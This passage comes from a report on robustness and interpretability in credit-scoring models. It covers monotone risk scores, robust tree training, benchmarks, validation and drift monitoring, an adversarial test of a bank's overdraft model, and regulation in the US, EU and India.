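The risk score is monotone because every rule has the form "at least", and this monotonicity allows training for robustness. Before training, the algorithm lowers every feature of each positive record by τ and raises every feature of each negative record by τ. If a monotone model classifies the shifted record correctly, it correctly classifies the whole box of radius τ around the original, for the same reason that a validator needs to check only one corner. The shift changes the weighted average by τ, so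 setting τ = γ/2 leaves half of the margin for learning.

The margins in real data are usually too small for the theorem to guarantee much. Moshkovitz and colleagues removed the records that prevented linear separation from 13 datasets and measured the margin of the rest. In six datasets, including all those made up mainly of continuous measurements, the margin was below 0.001. The guaranteed radius is then less than 0.05% of a feature's range, and the formula for the number of rules gives millions. Datasets of yes-or-no features had larger margins, up to 0.33, but an error in such a feature changes its value by 1, which is far outside the guaranteed radius.

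### What the experiments found

The risk scores did better in practice than the theorem guarantees. The table compares them with ordinary trees and with trees from a robust training algorithm. It covers the five datasets in which at least a third of the features take more than two values. "Distance" is the average size of the smallest change that flips a decision.

| Data | Accuracy: ordinary tree | Robust tree | Risk score | Distance: ordinary tree | Robust tree | Risk score |
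|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 94% | 96% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 65% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 76% | 79% | 82% | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Radar signals | 89% | 92% | 86% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Spam | 92% | 87% | 79% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

On the heart and breast cancer data, the risk score had roughly ten rules and was more accurate and more robust than the ordinary tree. On the spam data, it was 13 percentage points less accurate than the tree, with a small gain in distance. On the diabetes data, it had about two rules on average, and its 65% accuracy was no better than always answering "positive", because 65% of the records are positive.

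Moshkovitz and colleagues report that their method was the most robust, or tied for most robust, on 11 of the 13 datasets. Six of those datasets contain only yes-or-no features, though, and on most of these six the ordinary trees also score exactly 0.5. That score reflects the algorithms' convention of putting each threshold halfway between 0 and 1, and doesn't measure how many wrong answers on a form it would take to change a decision.

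### The time that robust training takes

Robust training used to be very slow, and some methods still are. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared eight ways to train forests and boosted ensembles on six datasets of at most about 10,000 records. These models are not readable, but two of the fastest methods, Groot and a heuristic called Robust, change only how a tree chooses its splits and work equally well on a single tree.

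The study set the size of the allowed change for each dataset, aiming to make an ordinary forest lose about a tenth of its correct answers. It then tuned every method for both ordinary and robust accuracy. The table gives medians over seven runs for German loan applications and for payment fraud.

| Method | Loans: accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training | Fraud: accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training |
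|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 73% | 70% | 0.04 s | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Groot forest | 70% | 69% | 0.6 s | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Robust forest | 74% | 71% | 0.15 s | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Robust boosting | 73% | 72% | 15 s | 78% | 78% | 47 min |

Two robust forests kept almost all their accuracy under attack on the fraud data, and training them took about two extra seconds. They had little advantage on the loan data because tuning alone had made the ordinary forest nearly as robust. Treant, another robust method, took 24 minutes on the thousand loan records and exceeded the time limit on the three larger datasets.

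Oddly, in the fraud result, a change that should have made an ordinary forest lose a tenth of its correct answers made this one lose nearly seven eighths, presumably because the two forests had different settings. According to the study, a model can look robust just because it gives the more common answer in almost every case.

The training times exclude tuning, which takes longer. Tuning for robustness requires verifying every candidate model on a validation set, and verifying the forests that train quickly took 10 to 100 times longer than training them. A lender that tunes a single tree or a scorecard avoids most of this extra time because each check is so fast.

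### The price of monotone constraints

Lenders usually judge a model that predicts loan defaults on how well it ranks borrowers by risk. The standard measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

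Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much AUC boosted ensembles lose under monotone constraints, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on five public datasets. He constrained a feature only if economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data supported a direction, and left ambiguous features, such as age, unconstrained.

Koklev compared each constrained model with an unconstrained one that used the same library, training data, test data and features. Koklev tuned both by trying the same 625 combinations of settings, or 256 for the largest dataset, with threefold cross-validation. The table gives the drop in AUC as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC.

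| Data | Training records | Constrained features | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 0.2% | −0.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

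The largest loss, 2.9%, would lower an unconstrained AUC of 0.80 to about 0.777. On the two largest datasets, the loss was at most about 0.2%. The Lending Club models were trained on loans issued up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, so the constraints still reduced AUC only slightly on later borrowers. On the German loans, CatBoost did slightly better with constraints, but with only 300 test records, the 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of 0.8%.

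AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so the predicted probabilities can worsen more than AUC does. On the Polish data, the constraints raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by about 13%. A bank that sets prices or capital from these probabilities would care more about this increase than about the 2.9%.

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, more missed payments could only lower the predicted risk. The average AUC loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2%. On the Polish data, the reversed constraints reduced AUC by only 1.6 times as much as the supposedly correct ones. Koklev takes this to mean that constraints in any direction substantially reduce AUC on this dataset. It could also mean that some of the 41 directions were wrong, or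 that risk is highest at both extremes of some financial ratios.

He suggests that constraints reduce accuracy little on large datasets because the model can still learn complex patterns from the unconstrained features, while the constraints keep it from fitting noise. Five datasets can't establish this, since the two largest also have the fewest features. The intervals come from resampling the test records of a single split, so they don't reflect how much the result would change with a different training sample.

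Even when constraints barely reduce accuracy, they don't make an ensemble of many trees readable. Five of the eight Lending Club features and 14 of the 23 Taiwanese ones also remained unconstrained, so a verifier would still have to search over those.

### Readable models against black boxes

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison on credit data. It tests 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, each with between 1,000 and 532,428 records. The comparison uses five-fold cross-validation, with 20 trials of automatic tuning per fold for each tunable method.

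The comparison was mainly about tabular foundation models. Each is a large network trained on a vast number of tables, mostly artificial ones. It takes a lender's past records as part of its input and predicts the outcome for new applicants without further training. These models ran without tuning. The best, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost was the best of the other kinds of model, which included conventional neural networks, with 0.750.

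The comparison doesn't include small trees, points scorecards or additive models with curves. The model it includes that is most similar to a scorecard is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Two further experiments compare logistic regression with the leading models, without tuning.

| Experiment | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
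| 750 records, nine datasets | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% defaults, six datasets | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% defaults, the same six | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, in which the model ranks the defaulter as riskier. In the second experiment, CatBoost ranks 770 of every 1,000 pairs correctly and logistic regression 716, a difference of 54. With only 750 records, the difference is 4, and when defaults are very rare, logistic regression is slightly ahead. These differences don't directly measure profit, which depends on where the lender sets its cut-off and how much it loses on each default.

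Logistic regression also predicted average default rates most accurately, with an average error of 0.08 percentage points across the 14 datasets. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14, by 1.42 points on average, which is 142 unexpected defaults per 10,000 loans. CatBoost predicted 1.27 points too many. A lender can correct such errors by recalibrating the model, so they matter less than a poor ranking.

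The foundation models lead CatBoost by 14 pairs in 1,000, but they are harder to verify. They are transformers, which are hard to verify even when small. Their predictions also depend on the past records in the input, so an error in those records could change the decision about a new applicant.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark covering many kinds of tables, is even less favourable to linear models. It ranks methods by Elo ratings, as in chess. With several versions of each model tuned and combined, linear models reached 919, LightGBM 1,532, and the best neural network 1,569. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, LightGBM would beat the linear models about 97% of the time. The ratings reflect only how often a method wins, so most of the wins could have been narrow.

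However, logistic regression doesn't represent readable models well. It assigns one weight to income, so it can't give the same points to all incomes above 40,000, as even a simple scorecard can. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared more flexible readable models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tuned each method with up to 50 trials and limited trees to a depth of 6.

On 79 classification datasets, EBMs performed slightly better overall than logistic regression, additive neural networks and small trees, which were about equal. The best model varied by dataset, and properties such as the number of records did not predict which it would be. On 137 regression datasets, EBMs were clearly better than linear models. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

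Billa and colleagues didn't include black-box models, but they cite an earlier comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* reports that EBMs are competitive with XGBoost and random forests, but it relies on a benchmark from InterpretML, the software library that provides EBMs. There is therefore less independent evidence that additive models match boosting on credit data than that plain logistic regression performs worse.

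### Many good models

Rudin disputes the supposed trade-off by arguing that a dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that some of them are likely to be simple. Researchers call the collection of these models the Rashomon set. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Rudin co-wrote, defines the set for additive models with few steps as all such models whose loss is at most θ. The loss combines prediction errors with penalties for large weights and for the number of steps.

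A program can search the set of models that are almost as good as the best one. If the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss near the best model is roughly a quadratic function of the weights, so these models fill a roughly ellipsoidal region. The program fits the largest ellipsoid it can inside that region. To find a monotone model, it looks for the point closest to the centre at which every step goes in the required direction. If that point is inside the ellipsoid, the set contains a monotone model.

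Sampling from the ellipsoid also helps with robustness. Suppose the score in a lender's model drops sharply when card use reaches 30%. A validator can check whether the other good models in the sample have the same drop. If many don't, the lender can choose one of those and lose almost no accuracy.

The best-known example comes from a competition that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018. FICO released anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for a line of credit and asked entrants for accurate predictions that people could understand. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a transparent model built from small additive scores, rather than a black box with explanations, and reported that it was as accurate as the neural networks they had tried.

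Moshkovitz and colleagues tested four kinds of readable model on a version of these data with 17 yes-or-no features. All four had an accuracy of 71% or 72%, even though one was a scorecard with about six terms and another was a tree with about 31 splits.

Their separation figures also limit how much more accurate any black box could be. They had to remove 21% of the records so that no two applicants had identical features but different outcomes. Any model gives identical applicants the same answer, so no model of these features can be right about more than 79% of the records. The real limit for new applicants is probably lower, because this calculation treats everyone with a unique combination of features as predictable.

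On similar data about people scored by COMPAS, accuracy is limited to 68%, and an ordinary decision tree already reaches 67%. A black box could gain at most about one point unless it used more detailed features. Much of the Rashomon argument may rest on the fact that complex models can add little accuracy when the outcome is largely unpredictable from the features.

The argument is weaker as a general claim. Zhong and colleagues write that sparse additive models perform almost identically to black boxes on most tabular datasets, but they take this from earlier work. Their set of models is defined relative to the best additive model, so it can contain millions of models that are all equally less accurate than a boosted ensemble.

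### When features interact

An additive model is less accurate than a more flexible one when the effect of one feature depends on another. In an invented example, loan applicants have a steady or seasonal income and repay in equal or seasonal instalments. The four combinations are equally common. The default rate is 5% when the instalments match the income and 25% when they don't.

Neither feature predicts default by itself, because people with steady and seasonal incomes both default 15% of the time, as do people on each of the two repayment plans. The best additive model therefore has an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. A tree with three splits separates all four groups and has an AUC of 0.70. An EBM with one two-feature term also has an AUC of 0.70 and remains readable, although each such term makes verification harder.

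Some interactions disappear if the lender chooses better features. The burden of an instalment depends on income, but a single feature, the ratio of instalment to income, captures this. An additive model on a logarithmic scale also captures it, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms.

A dataset of car evaluations in the experiments by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy models lose by adding up separate features. All its features are yes-or-no, so fitting a curve to each one can't improve on a weighted sum. No two identical cars have different labels, so a perfect model is possible. A weighted sum can classify at least 96% of the cars correctly, so interactions can add at most four percentage points. A tree with about 59 splits reached 97% on test data, but a scorecard with about ten terms and small whole-number weights reached only 91%,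 and the robust risk score 77%. Most of the loss on these data came from keeping the scorecard short and its weights simple, or from training it to be robust, rather than from adding up separate features.

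## Credit scoring

A bank's validators check a scorecard or boosted ensemble before the bank starts using it and while it is in use. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) divide this work into three parts: whether the design makes sense, whether the predictions match what borrowers later do, and whether both remain true over time. Most of the checks run the model on a sample of records, but a few cover every possible applicant, and a scorecard has an advantage in those.

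| Check | Scorecard | Boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of each feature's effect | exact, from the points | average curves from sampled records |
| Direction of each effect | proof, by comparing rows | proof with training constraints or a verifier, otherwise a sample |
| Errors in one application | proof, by adding up the worst rows | proof with a verifier, otherwise a sample |
| Random noise and stress scenarios | sample | sample |
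| Weak segments | sample | sample |
| Back-testing | sample | sample |
| Change in the population | sample | sample |

### What the sampling checks can miss

Without a constraint or a verifier, a validator tests by trial whether an ensemble's output moves in the right direction when an input changes. *Metamorphic Testing and exploration for Machine Learning credit score models* describes a systematic way to do this. Testers write down what the business expects, for example that a higher income should not lower the score, then change the inputs and check whether the output moves as expected. A failed test proves that the model violates an expectation, but a model that passes every test may still violate one on untested inputs.

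In a noise test, the validator adds small random errors to many records and measures how much accuracy falls. This gives a fair idea of how the model handles ordinary data errors, but an average over thousands of people hides a sudden drop that affects ten of them. In a stress test, the validator changes many records in the same direction, for example by cutting every income by a tenth. This shows how the model scores poorer applicants, but not how many of them would default in a recession.

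Weak-segment analysis divides borrowers into segments, such as young applicants with high card use, and looks for those where the model does badly. With enough segments, some will look bad by chance. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 5% default rate in each of 40 segments of 200 borrowers. The observed default rate in the worst segment will still typically exceed 8% by chance. A validator who finds such a segment should test it on new data before changing anything.

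Back-testing compares old predictions with what happened. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) sets out a strict schedule for an experiment on past loans. The initial training data end in December 2009, and the model scores the loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018. Any change made after one year's results takes effect only in the next year. With yearly retraining, the model for 2015 learns from loans issued between 2012 and 2014. A real lender could not always follow this schedule, because at the start of 2015 it would not yet know how most three-year loans from 2014 would end.

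Lenders also rarely find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, so back-testing covers mainly applicants the old model approved. Reading a scorecard doesn't reveal the missing outcomes either.

### Reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require American lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, whatever kind of model they use. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. The regulation's official commentary lets lenders choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

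On the first scorecard in this report, which has a cut-off of 100 points, an applicant with 55% card use, one missed payment and an income of 35,000 gets 30 + 10 + 22 = 62 points. The lowest passing score is 102, made up of 45 points for card use, 35 for payment record and 22 for income. Compared with applicants who get that score, she is 25 points short on missed payments, 15 short on card use and level on income, so the lender gives missed payments and card use as the reasons for refusing her.

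Now suppose the averages for all applicants are 39 points for card use, 31 for missed payments and 27 for income. She is then 9, 21 and 5 points short, so low income may appear as a third reason. Both lists describe her score accurately, but neither shows that she would pass with her present income if she fixed both card use and missed payments, and would fail if she fixed only one.

For a scorecard with independent features, the number of points by which an applicant falls short of the average for all applicants on each feature is the SHAP value with the sign reversed. Lenders that use SHAP to give reasons for denying credit therefore extend the old practice of basing reasons on these shortfalls to models that have no table of points. The reasons still depend on the comparison group, and they are also affected by the instability of SHAP estimates.

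In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research centre, and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools on models of credit card default. The experiment used credit bureau data and did not test a lender's live system. The models ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks, and the tools came from seven companies and from open-source libraries. Some tools reliably identified features connected with refusals, even for complex models, but none was best at every task. The results support using a carefully chosen tool to find reasons for refusals, but they are not evidence that a refusal or an approval would stay the same if the application contained an error.

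Searching for a changed application that gets a different decision links explanation and robustness more closely. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) proposes such searches for validating credit models at banks. The altered application gives the validator a counterexample and shows the applicant what would have led to approval. It is useful for either purpose only if somebody could really make such an application.

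### Attacking a bank's overdraft system

The best evidence from a deployed system is about this requirement. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked the model that BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg used to decide on overdrafts. The model had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. They ran the attacks on the bank's internal server with real past requests, so no money changed hands.

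The bank wanted an interpretable model, but after comparing single trees, forests and boosted ensembles, it chose a random forest of 500 trees, each up to eight levels deep. The forest used 46 features and classified 80% of test requests correctly. Staff reviewed the requests it rejected, but the bank approved safe-looking ones automatically. Wrong approvals were therefore more dangerous than wrong rejections, because nobody would review them until the borrower failed to repay.

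Three existing attacks changed the classification in 75%, 17% and 80% of attempts, two of them by attacking a neural network trained to imitate the forest. However, none of the altered requests could have occurred. The bank could not publish its real features, so Ghamizi and colleagues illustrate the rules for a valid request with similar ones. For example, a debt rate must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income, and a risk grade must be a whole number from 1 to 10. An attacker could change only 16 of the 46 features, since the others came from the bank's own assessments or from long account histories.

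The researchers then wrote CoEvA2, a search that takes the rules into account. It starts from a rejected request and makes 40 versions with random values in the 16 changeable features. In each of 10,000 rounds, it keeps the better half, combines pairs of survivors and alters some values at random. When ranking versions, it gives by far the most weight to obeying the rules, then to a large overdraft, and much less to getting the forest to approve the request and to keeping the change small.

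In a sample of 4,000 correctly rejected requests, CoEvA2 found feasible versions that the forest approved for 8.45%, or about 340 customers. This is a lower limit on the share that someone could exploit, because the search may have missed others. It doesn't measure robustness to typing errors, because the ranking hardly penalises large changes and a successful request might differ a lot from the original. The bank was worried that dishonest customers could get money, and the result shows that one with control over those 16 features sometimes could.

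When the researchers retrained the forest on the altered requests, the same attack failed, which is an improvement but does not prove that every other search would fail. Exact methods also had trouble with the rules. In a trial on FICO's public HELOC data, which had half as many features and simpler rules, an exact attack by Kantchelian and colleagues found no feasible example in 20 hours.

A validator with a scorecard can account exactly for simple rules about which feature values can occur together. Suppose one feature is the number of missed payments and another is the months since the last one. An ordinary box, which lets each feature vary separately, would include the impossible combination of no missed payments and a missed payment two months ago. The validator can instead list the possible pairs, add up the points for each pair, and use the worst total in place of two separate worst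 cases. The other features are still treated separately. This works when each rule links only a few features. A rule linking ten would make the list very long, even though anybody could still read the scorecard.

### Constrained models in use

Little public documentation shows which lenders use monotone models. In the October 2026 study of mortgages and other loans, Tan calls boosting with monotone constraints the de facto standard in credit modelling. Tan is more cautious in a companion study, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), describing constrained boosting as increasingly standard and noting that logistic scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending.

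Both studies mention monotone networks that Boardman and Huang invented to process a borrower's history. A credit bureau holds the patent. In one study Tan describes the networks as deployed, and in the other only as patented. The patent shows that the bureau thought the method worth protecting, but not how many decisions depend on it.

### When borrowers change

Lenders encounter drift far more often than deliberate attacks. A new advertising campaign may change the mix of applicants by bringing in younger people. A recession may make the same kind of applicant more likely to default. Researchers call this second kind of change, in the relation between applicants' features and default, concept drift.

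#### Measuring the change

Lenders commonly monitor the mix of applicants with the population stability index. For each row of a scorecard, they take the share of applicants in that row when the model was built, e, and the share now, a, then add up (a − e) × ln(a/e) across the rows. By convention, many treat a total below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change.

The second scorecard in this report gives 40 points for card use below 30%, 15 for 30% to 60%, and −20 above 60%. Suppose the shares of applicants in these three ranges change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 33% and 27%. The stability index is only about 0.05, too low to trigger a warning, but the average score falls by about five points. A lender that approves many people close to the cut-off would notice the difference.

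Inputs can also shift without a consistent fall in performance. *When to Retrain* (2026) found this in a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions, where 190 of 428 features shifted significantly between the first half and the second. With samples that large, the paper's statistical test can detect a gap of about half a percentage point between the two distributions, which may be far too small to matter. An alarm on the inputs is a reason to check outcomes, but retraining on every alarm could waste a lot of work.

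Loan outcomes take time to appear, though, so validators have to keep monitoring models between formal reviews. Many banks have historically treated validation as an annual event, according to a commentary for smaller American banks on Mondaq, a site for legal and professional articles.

#### Do simpler models last longer?

In an early example, David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) compares a simple linear classifier with a decision tree as the population of borrowers drifted. The data cover 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a major British bank between 1993 and 1997, about 9% of whom turned out to be bad risks. The linear classifier captured most of the difference between good and bad borrowers. The tree also picked up finer patterns, which became less and less relevant as applicants changed.

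The example is evidence for simplicity rather than readability, since people can read both a linear score and a small tree. It also concerns only one bank in the 1990s. In Koklev's experiment, monotone constraints did not improve accuracy on newer loans.

Tan's October study tests a model on loan and card datasets, not in a live system. The model summarises a borrower's history with two numbers. One is a running total in which each month's exposure is added to a fraction α of the previous total. The other is the highest exposure so far. With α = 0.5 and card use of 20%, 90% and 30% in three months, the total goes from 20 to 100 to 80, and the highest exposure is 90. Raising any month's exposure can't lower either number, so a score that rises with both is monotone in the whole history.

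For mortgages, the model used two public economic series to adjust how quickly older values lose weight in the running total, and to adjust other parts of the calculation. During the financial crisis, this raised the AUC with all five random seeds, by 0.006 to 0.013, on loans from Freddie Mac, one of the two large American mortgage agencies. On loans from Fannie Mae, the other agency, the gain was 0.015 to 0.021, but Tan treats this as a first estimate because the effect was discovered on the same data.

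Giving the model the same two series as ordinary input columns made the crisis predictions worse, but the ordinary columns did better on loans from the same period as the training data. A lender would therefore have to choose between the two methods without knowing whether a crisis was coming. In the pandemic, when payment holidays distorted the record of defaults, the gain on Fannie Mae loans was only a quarter to a third as large, and on Freddie Mac loans it was clear against only one of the two comparison models.

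Using a separate test on state-level data, Tan traced the crisis gain to better comparisons between groups of loans from different states and periods. The monotone curves alone could not have shown this. Ordinary recalibration can also correct differences between such groups, but only after borrowers have started to default.

Drift can also push applicants outside the range of the training data. In Tan's companion study, which used simulated borrowers, tree ensembles gave everyone beyond that range the same score, while a strictly increasing model kept ranking them. A scorecard behaves like the tree ensembles, because everyone in its top row gets the same points. An additive model with a sloping curve would keep ranking applicants, provided the slope still held outside that range.

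#### Finding the fault and fixing it

A readable model makes part of the diagnosis easy. In the card-use example, a validator can calculate exactly how much each row contributed to the fall in the average score. If defaults then rise among people with 30% to 60% card use, the validator can look up the number the model assigns to that row. With a boosted ensemble, a validator can find the same group by comparing predictions and defaults in each segment, but no single number in the ensemble explains its prediction for that group.

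The advantage is larger for repair, because retraining an ensemble can change the decision on any applicant. Lowering the row from 15 points to 10 takes exactly 5 points from everyone in that row and changes nobody else's score. The new value is still above the next row's −20, so the score still falls as card use rises.

A bank could avoid retraining by adding an overlay, a manual adjustment on top of the ensemble, that subtracts 5 points from the same group. Its side effects are equally limited, but it may create a new fault. Some applicants' scores would rise as their card use passed 60%, unless the ensemble's own score fell by at least 5 points there for every applicant. A validator would need a verifier to check this. Even for the scorecard, an easy correction may be the wrong one, because the lender originally fitted the points for all features together and the real cause might be a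 change in incomes.

There is a good argument that readable models are easier to repair than black-box models, but hardly anyone has measured whether they are. Neither Hand nor Tan compares how long people needed to find and fix a fault in each kind of model. Rudin's team and others have shown that people can edit additive models, but not that lenders who use them recover faster from a change in the economy.

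### What the rules require

The main American, European and Indian texts call for reasons, evidence and oversight, and leave the lender to choose a model that makes these possible. None of them requires a transparent credit model or a formal proof of robustness.

#### United States

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped model validation since 2011, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers ordinary statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI.

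The regulators expect validators to examine a model's design, compare its output with real outcomes and monitor it as products, clients and markets change. When the theory behind a model is hard to assess, they accept interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical. They don't mention monotonicity. Tan's October study says the old guidance made monotonicity a governance requirement, but the companion study acknowledges that regulators do not require it for every input.

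The regulators count complexity as a source of risk and expect the rigour of testing to match a model's complexity and importance, so a simple scorecard may need less testing. The guidance excludes simple calculations and fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them, but lenders usually derive a scorecard's points statistically, so even a simple scorecard usually needs validation.

In its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so the position may change. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, because that duty comes from separate law.

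#### European Union

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that data protection law entitled a woman to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data in an automated credit assessment. After the assessment, a mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough as an explanation. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

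The ruling distinguishes a model that experts can read from an explanation for the person concerned. A lender with a fully transparent model can still fail to provide that explanation if it sends applicants a table of coefficients. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A robustness check calculates something close to this, but a lender can satisfy the Court's suggestion with a single example of a changed result, without proving anything about the other inputs in the box.

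The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers will have to make high-risk systems transparent enough for lenders to interpret the output, and suitably accurate and resilient to errors. People affected by a decision will be able to ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. A black-box model with good documentation and explanations could meet the transparency requirement, and the Act doesn't define resilience as a property that a program must prove.

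#### Advice from the Financial Stability Institute

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, advises supervisors but doesn't make law. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. They still suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models where these perform better, if banks manage the added risk with safeguards such as monitoring and human oversight. On the credit data described earlier, the difference in performance between more and less explainable models varies a great deal.

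#### India

The Reserve Bank of India came closest to describing local robustness. Its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (June 2026) asked lenders to ensure that similar inputs don't lead to "excessive or unexplained variation" in an AI model's outputs. The draft didn't define how similar two inputs had to be, so a validator would have had no definite property to prove. It also asked lenders to test for abnormal inputs and manipulation, and to add controls, such as more frequent validation or limits on use, where a model could not be fully explained.

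The central bank issued more flexible final guidance on 3 December 2026. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the guidance sets no uniform validation standards or deadline. Lenders remain responsible for models they buy and must identify and reduce the risks when a supplier doesn't disclose enough.

A lender that can't see inside a supplier's model may use other checks. Business Standard lists comparing outputs with benchmarks, back-testing, and assessing how stable and robust the outputs are. Because the lender sees only outputs, it would normally assess stability and robustness on a sample of inputs.

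One useful exception is a score that the supplier can prove is monotone in every feature. The lender can then use the one-corner check, which needs only a single output. But the lender can't establish monotonicity from outputs alone, so it would need the supplier's proof and a way to confirm that the proof applies to the model it queries.
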